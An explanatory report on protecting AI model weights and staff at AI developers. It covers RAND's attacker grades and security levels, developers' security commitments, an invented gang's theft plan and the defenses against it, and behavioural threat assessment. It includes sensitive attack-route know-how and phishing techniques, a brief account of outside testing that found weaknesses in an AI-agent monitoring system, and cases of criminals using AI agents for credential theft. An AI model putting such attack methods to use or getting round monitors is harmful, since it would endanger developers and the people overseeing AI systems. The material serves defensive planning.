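Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection that should probably stop the matching grade of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. RAND assigned defenses to levels by a simple rule, which it then adjusted with the experts. Under this rule, if an attack route scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 3 for OC3, the defense against it first appears at SL3.

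| Level | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Two-step login, regular software updates, access logs, backups |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Few people with access to weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Isolated storage for weights, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |

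SL5 is meant to defend against the highest-priority attacks by the strongest states. Against criminals and hacktivists, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. SL2 should stop most opportunists, but it doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. A developer that expects an attack by a determined gang or a disloyal employee therefore needs SL3.

At SL3, the defender assumes that the attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a colleague's login or a security flaw nobody else knows about. Staff who need the weights use them through software that makes copying difficult. Suppliers need equally strong security, so a developer that keeps its weights on a compute provider's machines can't reach SL3 alone.

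RAND also notes that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak required a criminal gang, since Meta had given LLaMA to outside researchers and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

### Protecting what people know

RAND extended the method in a second study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published on July 20. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

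The second study lists 44 routes in the same nine categories. Six are specific to insights, including leaks by former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and drawing a researcher out in conversation. The study also defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five grades of attacker. A developer can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

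An insight may fit in a few sentences, while the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes that a thief has to move without anyone noticing. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the one behind the transformer, the design used in most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A company can't encrypt what an engineer remembers or take it back when she resigns, and it often has no right to object, since people who change jobs lawfully take their general skills with them.

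Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the main defense is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only what they need. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the relevant teams. ISL3 adds formal compartments with access lists, and researchers start to notice the restrictions. By ISL5 the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about when it was worth the expense.

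Some ways of obtaining insights scored as feasible even for OC1 attackers, such as through exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. But an amateur who learned a training technique would have trouble using it, because that takes chips, data and engineers. Most criminals would have to sell the insight or hold it for ransom, whereas anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights immediately.

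### What developers promise

Anthropic calls its current safeguards ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk report, ASL-3 security is meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's maker).

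ASL-3 is therefore weaker than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. It covers the gangs in OC3 but not the best-placed insiders. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that the danger it had in mind, help with making chemical or biological weapons, depended on many people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from someone finding a reliable way to trick the model than from theft, and that few employees could steal the model.

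A small number of possible thieves is only mildly reassuring, because one employee who publishes the weights gives everyone a model without safeguards. LLaMA spread across the internet after a single leak.

Anthropic's wording has also become less definite. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to assess whether weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated October 19, 2026, Anthropic hopes to be highly protected against attempts by "most attackers", and says it can't assure a particular level of effectiveness against future attempts. The newer wording is probably realistic, but harder to check, because nobody knows how many attackers there are or which count toward "most".

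The consequences of falling short have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. The recommendations include security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level if its competitors don't.

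Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Its recommendation for the weapons threshold was therefore meant to stop opportunists, while Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to stop organized gangs as well.

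The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead listed kinds of control that the company's more dangerous models should have, such as restricted access, monitoring and independent audits, without tying them to a grade of attacker. This makes it easier to check whether a control exists, but harder to tell which attackers the controls together are meant to stop. Both documents date from 2025, and either company may have set a higher target since.

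The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The measures against insiders include background checks on people with access to the weights. A draft from March 2025 set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each company define its own goal, so two companies can both follow the code while preparing for very different insiders. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

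### Who checks?

Outsiders can verify little of this. In its August report, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its weights, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people, but it redacted its caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six. The redaction is reasonable because a public list of weaknesses would help thieves, but without the caveats, readers can't tell whether the controls are good enough.

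Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. The company must get a full outside review of a risk report if a model can automate AI research and the report is too heavily redacted for the public to assess the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request an outside review of all or part of any risk report, but the results may stay private. METR, an organization that tests AI models, has reviewed part of an earlier report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers automated research, not theft.

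According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The exercise suggests that a few weeks of outside testing can find problems a company has missed, although it didn't test weight security either. There seems to be no published outside test of whether a leading developer could stop an OC3 operation.

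### A gang that wants the weights

Tern Labs, a tenant of the invented compute provider Calder Fen Cloud, has a defense contract. Eight experienced criminals plan to steal Tern's model weights and demand $10 million. They have $300,000, four months, servers left over from earlier crimes, and a login bought from someone who had hacked Calder Fen's maintenance contractor. The example assumes that Tern's security team knows all this, although a real team never would.

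The team first checks that RAND's framework applies. It does, because the gang wants to copy the weights. If the gang only wanted to lock Tern's systems, the framework would not apply.

The team then grades the gang as OC3, because it exceeds OC2 in people, time and money and is within OC3 on all three. The login makes this less clear, since RAND assumes that an outside gang at OC3 starts with no access. The team keeps the grade because it decides that buying a login is well within a $1 million budget. If the gang had recruited one of the contractor's technicians instead, it would have combined a gang's resources with an insider's access, and the team would plan for an attacker stronger than OC3.

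Then the team scores the likely routes. Like RAND, it assumes only basic security, so that it doesn't count a defense before deciding whether it needs one. These scores are invented.

| Route | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's remote access | 5 | The gang already has the login |
| Tricking an engineer out of a login | 4 | Gangs do this all the time |
| Bribing an engineer | 3 | The money is there, but the engineer might report the offer |
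| Finding an unknown flaw | 3 | Two members have done it before |
| Carrying drives out of the data center | 2 | Someone would have to go there |
| Armed break-in | 1 | Nobody in the gang would try it |

Every route above 1 needs a defense, so the team has to cover five of the six. Tern is at SL2 and needs SL3. RAND's list of SL3 measures isn't ordered by which to buy first, and the team starts with the contractor route because it is already open.

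It also limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Tern's weights fill two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 million bits per second, copying them would take

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds

or about 18 and a half days. Someone would have to miss the transfer for more than two weeks. The limit works only if the gang can't switch it off or find a second copy elsewhere.

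Finally, the team has to decide how much risk to accept, because SL3 is only supposed to make success unlikely. Suppose it cuts a gang's chance of success to 2%. If ten such gangs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. RAND's scores are for a single operation too, and a famous developer should expect more than one.

### A group that wants to disrupt or frighten

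Now suppose five people are furious about Tern's defense contract. They have $3,000, a few weeks and little technical skill. They have given up on the lawful campaign against the contract and plan to flood Tern's chatbot with traffic, send its engineers threats that mention their children, and damage the power equipment outside Calder Fen's fence.

This is OC2 at most by RAND's definitions, and Tern is already at SL2, so the method wrongly implies that Tern has nothing more to do. Encrypting the weights doesn't keep a chatbot online, and two-person approval doesn't help an engineer who is afraid to go home. Calder Fen's guards may never see the power equipment. A few SL1 and SL2 measures would still help, such as backups, office security and a fast incident response team.

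RAND acknowledges that its framework covers only theft, and that protecting a model's availability and integrity (keeping it running and unaltered) also matters. "SL3" in a company's policy therefore doesn't mean safe from everyone in OC3. A gang that wipes Tern's servers or secretly corrupts its training data is just as capable as one that steals the weights, but SL3 wasn't designed to stop it.

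Some protections against theft can make disruption worse. RAND recommends that developers keep weights in a few closely monitored places, but a company that fears sabotage would want copies at several distant sites. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to the strict rules, even when systems are down. That may be right for protecting a secret from a hostile state, but it would lengthen an outage caused by a saboteur.

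RAND's grades also mean less for violence and threats. Ten professionals are much more likely than one amateur to steal weights, but not much more likely to frighten someone. Whoever fired at Ron Gibson's front door in Indianapolis needed almost nothing that RAND measures. Willingness matters more than resources in these cases, and assessors judge it from a person's conduct.

A company could address this by setting separate targets for theft, disruption and harm to people. Anthropic has partly done this. The security goals in its roadmap cover sabotage and manipulation of its models as well as theft, and in October 2026 it added a goal for the physical security of data centers because it is building more of its own.

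### Does AI make the grades obsolete?

RAND's grades depend heavily on how many skilled people an attacker has, and AI agents can now do much of those people's work. If RAND's "several weeks" means one month and its "several months" means four, an OC2 operation takes one person-month of work and an OC3 operation takes 40. A lone hacker whose AI agents made him 40 times as productive could do as much work in one month as an OC3 gang does in four.

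Some attackers seem to be moving in that direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist with stolen API keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy, who each attacked many victims in ways that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, used AI agents for nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. In another case, an attacker used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

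These are the most striking cases that Anthropic found, so they are weak evidence about the typical attacker. Anthropic also studied a broader sample of 832 banned accounts, and rated 33% of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. Some of that increase could be due to changes in whom the company catches.

The definitions don't need to change. They describe what an operation can do, so an analyst can count the agents' work and move the lone hacker up to OC3. However, the feasibility scores and the lists of defenses still go out of date. RAND's 2026 study reproduces the 2024 definitions unchanged, and its expert ratings come mainly from a workshop in May 2025, 14 months before publication. A company that relies on the scores should redo them itself, perhaps every few months.

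AI helps with some attack routes more than others. It can search for flaws, write convincing messages and sort stolen data, but it can't walk into a data center, and a lone hacker who wants to bribe an engineer still needs money and nerve. The same person might be OC3 for hacking and OC1 for everything physical. RAND's route-by-route scores can show this difference, which its single scale hides.

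For Anthropic's promise, this matters most with zero-days. The promise covers criminals but excludes states that combine several zero-days. CyberScoop reports that one AI workflow in Anthropic's cases produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Many such findings turn out to be useless. But if a criminal gang could use AI to find and combine real ones, Anthropic would be promising to stop the gang while saying that it can't stop a state with the same ability. It would have to improve its defenses or narrow the promise.

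### What if a state lends its tools?

Front groups cause a similar problem. Handala calls itself a group of volunteers, but Iran's intelligence ministry very likely controls it. RAND's method handles this in principle, because it grades an operation by its actual resources and uses labels such as "cybercrime syndicates" only as examples. If a ministry supplies 100 specialists and $10 million, the operation counts as OC4.

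A victim rarely knows what a state supplied to its attackers. The attackers who targeted the medical company Stryker took over an administrator's account, which a skilled criminal gang could also have done. Their method shows the least they were capable of, and they may have had much better tools that they didn't need.

A state might also lend an otherwise ordinary gang a single tool, such as a zero-day. The operation is then OC4 on the route that uses it and OC3 on the rest. Raising every defense to SL4 for one tool would be very expensive, so a company would do better to add a second, independent barrier wherever a single unknown flaw would let someone reach the weights.

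A state that uses a rare hacking tool risks exposing it, because the victim may find the flaw it exploits and report it to the software's maker, who can then fix it for everyone. A state is unlikely to take that risk for a list of marketing contacts, but it might for the weights of a leading model. A developer could therefore reasonably prepare for OC3 attackers in most of its business and for OC4 attackers around its weights.

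Anthropic said in its August report that neither it nor any other frontier developer can currently meet the standard needed to stop the attackers excluded from its security promise. Those attackers would include a front group with a state's best tools, even though the promise covers hacktivists.

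## How do assessors judge whether a threatening person or group will act?

When a stranger writes that he is coming to the office with a gun, the company needs to know whether he will, and RAND's grades can't help with that. Security teams and police use behavioral threat assessment, in which they judge whether a person is moving toward violence based on conduct and not on opinions alone. It works reasonably well on one person if the assessor can find out more about them, but it is much worse at picking a few dangerous people out of thousands of angry strangers.

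### Making a threat and posing one

People who pose a threat, meaning they are moving toward doing harm, often don't make one by saying so. In a 1999 study for the US Secret Service, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil looked at 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans, or approached them intending to, since 1949. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand.

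Someone who intends to attack gains nothing by warning the guards, while someone who wants to vent or frighten people can do so just by sending a threat. Assessors still can't ignore threats, because a few people carry them out. A threat from a former partner or a colleague is usually a worse sign than the same words from a stranger. Attackers who never warn the target often tell someone else, such as a friend or an online forum, which assessors call leakage.

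### What assessors look for

One published instrument is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), which the American forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy designed for assessing people who might commit ideological violence alone or in a very small group. Eight of its 18 items are "warning behaviors", recent changes in conduct that suggest an attack may be getting closer. The examples in the table are invented.

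| Warning behavior | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Gets a weapon soon after settling on a target |
| Fixation | A preoccupation that crowds out the rest of life | Stops going to work in order to write about one executive |
| Identification | Seeing himself as a soldier for a cause, or as the heir of an earlier attacker | Takes a past attacker's name online |
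| Novel aggression | Violence of a new kind for him, perhaps to test himself | Beats up a stranger, with no history of fighting |
| Energy burst | A sudden increase in activity related to the target | Makes several trips in a week after months at home |
| Leakage | Telling a third party | Tells a friend to watch the news on Friday |
| Last resort | Believing that only violence is left and time is short | Writes that every lawful route has closed |
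| Direct threat | Telling the target or the police | Emails the executive that he will kill her |

The other ten items are longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance mixed with moral outrage, a failed career, dependence on an online community, mental disorder and past criminal violence. Many harmless people have several of these. Meloy therefore advises monitoring someone who shows only these characteristics, and intervening if even one warning behavior appears.

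TRAP-18 is an example of structured professional judgment, in which the assessor works through a fixed list with written definitions, marks each item as present, absent or unknown, and then decides what the whole pattern means. No total score decides the result, because one weapon purchase may matter more than six milder signs. A car insurer can add up points for age and past accidents because it has records of millions of drivers, but nobody has data on enough attacks on AI companies to work out what the points should be. Two assessors who rely on instinct instead may look at completely different things and never find out why they disagree.

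#### Has anyone shown that it works?

Meloy and colleagues first tried the list on 22 people who had carried out attacks in Europe and found that separate coders mostly agreed on which items were present. Meloy and the criminologist Paul Gill then applied it to 111 lone-actor terrorists in Europe and North America. About 70% showed at least half of the items.

That figure doesn't measure whether the items distinguish attackers from other angry people, because everyone in the sample was an attacker. A 2019 study by Meloy and others is more informative because it compared attackers with people who had worried the security services but hadn't attacked anyone, though it covered fewer than 60 people in all. Some items, including preparation for an attack, were more common among the attackers, while others didn't separate the two groups.

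All these studies are retrospective. The coders usually know who attacked, and investigators examine attackers' lives much more closely than other people's, so they find more warning signs. The samples are small, and TRAP-18's developer took part in much of the research. No large study seems to have scored people first and then tracked what they did. Such a study would be hard to run, because no responsible assessor would leave a high-scoring person alone to see whether the score was right. TRAP-18 is fairly well supported as a checklist for keeping assessors consistent, but only weakly supported as a way to predict attacks.

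### Three incidents at Anthropic

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal described three incidents involving Anthropic, based on police and other records. None of the men in these incidents seems to have had much of an ideology, so TRAP-18 doesn't fit them neatly. But an assessor could still use its eight warning behaviors, because they come from wider research on planned violence.

On April 15, five days after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's San Francisco lobby by following an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope marked with a top executive's name. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest.

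This man threatened nobody and said he was trying to save a life. He is probably still the one to look into first, because he traveled to the building, got past a barrier and focused on one person. Someone who believes in a murder plot may only want someone to listen, or he may come to think he has a part in the plot himself. An assessor would want to know what was in the envelope, whether he had come before, and whether he was ill. Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, where police and mental health staff work together on people who pursue politicians and royalty, found psychotic illness in 86 of 100 cases it studied. If this man was also ill, treatment might protect the executive better than another guard would.

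The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin employees' children, as "punishment" for what he said was the theft of his work. Police classified it as a terroristic threat but did not arrest anyone. The man said he had "no actual desire to physically harm anyone".

His denial is weak evidence, because he would probably have told police the same thing whether or not he meant the threat. The horror of the language isn't strong evidence either. Assessors would learn more from whether he had tried to identify any of the children, come near the office or talked about weapons. He also believed that Anthropic had stolen from him, a grievance that would remain after the police left.

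In June Anthropic reported an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund and couldn't reach a person. He wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol and talk about his money. This threat is more specific than the applicant's, since he named a weapon and a place. But he was obviously using it to get something the company could easily give him, which an assessor would find mildly reassuring. A phone call from a person might end the matter. Somebody should still find out whether he owned a pistol and had made plans for the trip, which would have been well over 1,000 miles.

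A company that automatically gave refunds to people who threatened it would get more threats. But the company can report the man to the police and also fix his billing problem, which other customers who can't reach a human would presumably like fixed too.

### Following a case over time

A single message is usually not enough to judge by, so assessors keep cases open and look for change. Anthropic's spokesman told the Journal that the company tracks concerning behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process", which lets it notice escalation early. Several people involved in the incidents Anthropic reported to police were already in that process.

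The company has published little about how this works, and its statement doesn't include the criteria for adding or removing people or how many people the process covers. Several of the reported individuals were already in it, which would be a good sign that it picks the right people if it covered 50 people, but would mean very little if it covered 50,000.

An example shows how case management works. Tern Labs, the invented AI developer with a defense contract, starts getting angry emails from a man who opposes the contract.

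| Week | What Tern learns | What the security team does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He has sent 12 abusive emails about the contract | Saves them and checks for earlier contact |
| 4 | He names an engineer and asks where her children go to school | Warns the engineer, calls the police, and has one person handle all his messages |
| 7 | His sister tells police that he has lost his job and says he has "tried everything" | Shares what it knows; an officer and a nurse visit him |
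| 10 | He is getting treatment, and the emails have stopped | Keeps the case open and sets a date to review it |
| 30 | He has written a polite letter to his representative, still opposing the contract | Closes the case and deletes most of the file |

His opinion of the contract was the same in week 30 as in week 1. The team's concern rose and fell with his actions, and the letter gave them no reason to reopen anything.

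Intervening can also go wrong. A heavy-handed police visit might humiliate him, make him lose a new job and give him a better reason to hate Tern. Closing cases is also difficult because a manager who closes one too early may be blamed for a death, while nobody is likely to complain about a file that stays open for years. Fixed review dates help, especially if someone has to justify keeping the file open.

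### What a count of threats can measure

Liferaft, a company that scans social media and the dark web for large corporations, told the Journal that online threats against AI chiefs and data centers grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, then declined somewhat in June. Liferaft sells monitoring, so it benefits when companies are alarmed, but its disclosure of the June decline suggests that it wasn't only trying to frighten customers.

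The larger problem is that the figure counts posts, not people. One angry person may have written many of them, and others may be repeats of the same joke. A sevenfold rise could also be from 20 posts to 140 or from 20,000 to 140,000. The April attacks were in the news during these months, which gave people who had never thought about Altman's house a reason to post hostile comments. The total also depends on the search terms used.

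A count like this can help assessors decide where to look, because it can show whether hostile talk is increasing, what it is about, and whether it has begun to concentrate on a particular building or person. It can't show how many people are involved, whether they mean what they say, or whether any of them could carry out an attack. The man accused of firebombing Altman's home would barely have registered in such a count, since none of his posts on PauseAI's forum explicitly called for violence. By CSIS's count, threats also rose without a similar rise in attacks.

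### Five attackers among 100,000 angry people

Suppose 100,000 people post hostile things about AI companies, and five of them will attack someone. A company buys a test that catches 95% of future attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and no real test has shown anything close to this accuracy.

| | Will attack | Won't attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.75 | 1,000 | about 1,005 |
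| Not flagged | 0.25 | 98,995 | about 98,995 |
| Everyone | 5 | 99,995 | 100,000 |

The test finds about five attackers and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that a flagged person will attack is

4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 1,000) ≈ 0.5%

or about one in 210. The mistakes outnumber the successes because there are so few attackers to find. To get as many true alarms as false ones, the test would have to wrongly flag about one harmless person in 20,000, which is 200 times better than one in 100.

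The test is still useful, because a flagged poster is about 95 times as likely to be dangerous as the average poster, whose chance is one in 20,000. A second check that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently would leave about ten false alarms and 4.5 attackers, so nearly one in three of the people still flagged would be dangerous.

The second check accounts for most of the cost. An analyst has to find out whether the person has bought a weapon, traveled or frightened their family, because another scan of the same posts would probably mistake sarcasm for a threat again. At ten hours a case, 1,005 cases would take about 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five analysts.

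What the company may fairly do depends on how far it has narrowed the list of possible attackers. Odds of one in 210 might justify spending a few minutes reading a person's public posts, but they don't justify telling the police that he is about to kill someone or telling his employer anything. The test also misses any attacker who doesn't post.

### Judging a group

TRAP-18 is poorly suited to assessing a campaign with hundreds of members. Another instrument, the Multi-Level Guidelines, covers the individual, their place in the group, the group itself, and its relations with society. An assessor using it might ask whether a group tells members not to hurt people, and what its leaders do when someone does. Secret cells, lists of named employees and praise for an earlier attack are warning signs. CSIS's signs of a coming wave, such as attackers copying each other, apply to whole movements.

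A group's average behavior is also misleading. Palestine Action's typical actions were little help in predicting its few grave ones, which are little help in judging someone who only held a sign. An assessor should look at the faction planning a raid separately from the people who attend the marches. The marchers may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

### Police and the opponents of data centers

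American agencies have begun to assess opposition to AI in general terms. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* relays Wired's reporting on leaked documents said to come from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, and state and local agencies. In one, a New York office warned that over the next five years AI may fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest" and extremist violence. In another, a fusion center in western Pennsylvania (an office that shares intelligence between federal, state and local agencies) said that states, criminals or extremists may target data centers.

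The agencies have reason to be interested, since someone shot at a councilor's home and officials elsewhere are getting threats (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). But the forecasts use "may" so often that no event could prove them wrong, and they give officers little idea of whom to leave alone. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organization, told Wired that the reports belong to a long tradition of treating protest, or even strong opinions, as a precursor to violence. He called suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" because they are often vague and let officers see what they expect to see.

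Whatever one thinks about the right to protest, opposition to a local AI data center is almost useless as a warning sign, and the arithmetic supports Reynolds on this point. About seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center near their homes. Even if every future attacker were among them, learning that somebody is an opponent would raise the estimated risk that they will attack by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. A risk of five in 100,000, for example, would rise to at most about seven in 100,000.

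Arrests are also a poor sign that protesters will turn violent. *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026) reports that by early August police had arrested at least 37 people that year for protesting against data centers, and that most had acted peacefully and broken only minor rules. Police arrested one person who had spoken for a few seconds too long at a public hearing. An analyst would be wrong to count that arrest as a sign of growing extremism, because it reflects how strictly the council enforced its time limit. Abrams recommends focusing narrowly on signs of violent intent while also responding meaningfully to the public's complaints. When she wrote, fourteen states were already considering pauses in data center construction.

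### Is Anthropic tracking activists?

On September 9, 2026, the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect published an investigation by the reporter Boguslaw, who wrote that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists and taking a "pre-crime" approach to security. He relied mainly on a job advertisement, a podcast and the company's reports to police.

The advertisement was for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats including terrorism, crime, activism and states' targeting of AI companies. In the podcast, recorded in 2025, an Anthropic security manager described an executive's visit to a big city. Samdesk, which sells early warnings of disruptive events, alerted Anthropic about an hour ahead that organizers had moved a protest to an earlier time. Anthropic changed the executive's route and used a hotel's service entrance.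 Another manager said the general goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative" threat management.

Anthropic didn't answer the Prospect's request for comment. It later rejected the article's headline and framing, according to the Italian report *Anthropic nella bufera*, from TecnoAndroid. The company said it was not building a predictive system to monitor activists and had never said it was, and that it runs an ordinary physical security operation to keep employees safe. It didn't dispute the wording of the advertisement, and said activism is one of many kinds of risk such a team watches.

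The public evidence fits Anthropic's account better than the "pre-crime" label. Despite its title, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) finds no evidence that the company can predict who will commit a crime, investigated anyone at the protest, or used Claude to monitor the protest. Anthropic's usage policy bars customers from using its products for predictive policing.

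Boguslaw still has a point about the advertisement, which asks someone to "track" activism and lists it alongside terrorism. That wording covers both learning that a march will pass a hotel at three o'clock and keeping a file on a marcher, and the company needs to do the first far more often than the second. For example, the guards who patrol Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices authorized a strike shortly before the article appeared, and Anthropic told staff to work from home. It needed to know the date of any picket but had no need to investigate the guards. Anthropic could replace "activism" with "violence or disruption aimed at our staff" and still cover everything it says it wants.

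### When people threaten violence to a chatbot

An AI developer also has information that other companies lack, because people tell its chatbot what they are thinking. On August 14, 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in his sights. Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?* reports that Anthropic alerted San Francisco police five days later but refused to show them the full messages, citing internal policy. Police didn't arrest him, and he later said he was joking.

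That decision is hard to defend. Police didn't need his name unless the danger was serious, and if it was, five days was a long time and officers needed the exact words to judge it. By November the company was handling a similar case differently. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* reports that the company forwarded a South Korean user's messages and information to the FBI after he threatened to blow up its headquarters. Korean police searched his apartment on December 2, found no explosives, and decided there was no immediate danger, and he too said he had been joking.

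In September a Florida woman who used Claude as a diary allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. After Anthropic's reviewers told police, prosecutors charged her with making a written threat. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* notes that the Florida law covers threats sent in a way that another person may see, so a court may have to decide whether a diary kept with a chatbot counts. To an assessor, such an entry looks more like leakage than a threat because she didn't send it to the sheriff, and that is a reason to take it more seriously.

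The best argument for monitoring is the case of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI's safety team had flagged Van Rootselaar's account for conversations about gun violence but didn't tell police because the conversations fell short of its threshold, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*. The province is suing OpenAI and alleges that the company had identified the account eight months before the attack. That is long enough for somebody to visit, talk to the family and ask about guns, a second check that a scan of messages can't provide. Still, a call to the police might have changed nothing, and OpenAI must have flagged many users who never hurt anyone.

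Companies have a strong incentive to report too much because they suffer much of the harm if they miss an attacker, whereas the harm from a mistaken raid falls on a harmless user. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, sympathizes with Anthropic because it could face heavy liability if it stayed silent and a crime followed. He adds that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people whom the police shouldn't be targeting.

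Outsiders can't tell how often either mistake happens. Anthropic publishes a count of government requests for user data, but it leaves out the reports Anthropic makes on its own initiative. The count for the second half of 2025 included no emergency requests from law enforcement. Anthropic could publish how many conversations its reviewers read, how many they passed to police, and how many of those led to a charge, without naming anyone or revealing what triggers a review.

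## Which defenses reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Assessors can't reliably identify the next attacker, so companies also need defenses that don't depend on knowing who it will be. The cheapest of these protect logins, and the evidence for them is much better than for bodyguards.

### Stopping stolen logins

Multifactor login asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. To estimate how much it helps, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service. Specialists had reviewed some suspicious accounts by hand, and the researchers used random samples to scale those results up to all accounts. They estimated that attackers got into 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor login and 0.0079% of accounts with it. The reduction in risk is

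1 − (0.0079 ÷ 1.0071) ≈ 99.2%

The study was observational, and organizations that turn on multifactor login probably have other good security practices too. The researchers also worked for Microsoft, which sells the service. But a second test gives stronger evidence. In 7,861 cases, an attacker tried to log in with the correct password to an account with multifactor login, and the extra step stopped 98.6% of them.

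Targeted attacks are harder to stop. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which extra login checks blocked every automated attack but only 76% of targeted ones. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) puts the share blocked at over 99% for identity-based attacks in general. A company facing a determined gang shouldn't rely on that figure, because the gang can build a fake login page that passes whatever an employee types, including the login code, to the real page within seconds.

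A security key, a small device that each employee carries, defeats this trick. Its reply to a login request is tied to the web address of the site requesting it, so a reply given to a fake site is useless on the real one. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) describes an attack in which at least 76 employees of the internet infrastructure company received text messages in under a minute with a link to a fake login page. Three of them entered their passwords, but when the attacker tried to log in with these, the keys blocked the attempt. Around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded at Twilio, a communications company. Cloudflare sells security products and this compares only two companies, but Cloudflare's employees did make the mistake that the keys are meant to protect against.

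Keys don't help if the company's help desk gives an attacker access. Extortionists using the ShinyHunters name have persuaded employees by phone to give up their logins, then registered their own devices for multifactor authentication. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) recommends that help desks call employees back on a number already on file and get a manager's approval before resetting anything. It also suggests a live video call in which the employee holds up an ID, though AI-generated video has probably made that check weaker than the callback.

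Other intruders don't need a login. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), software flaws were the starting point for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years.

### Limiting what one login can do

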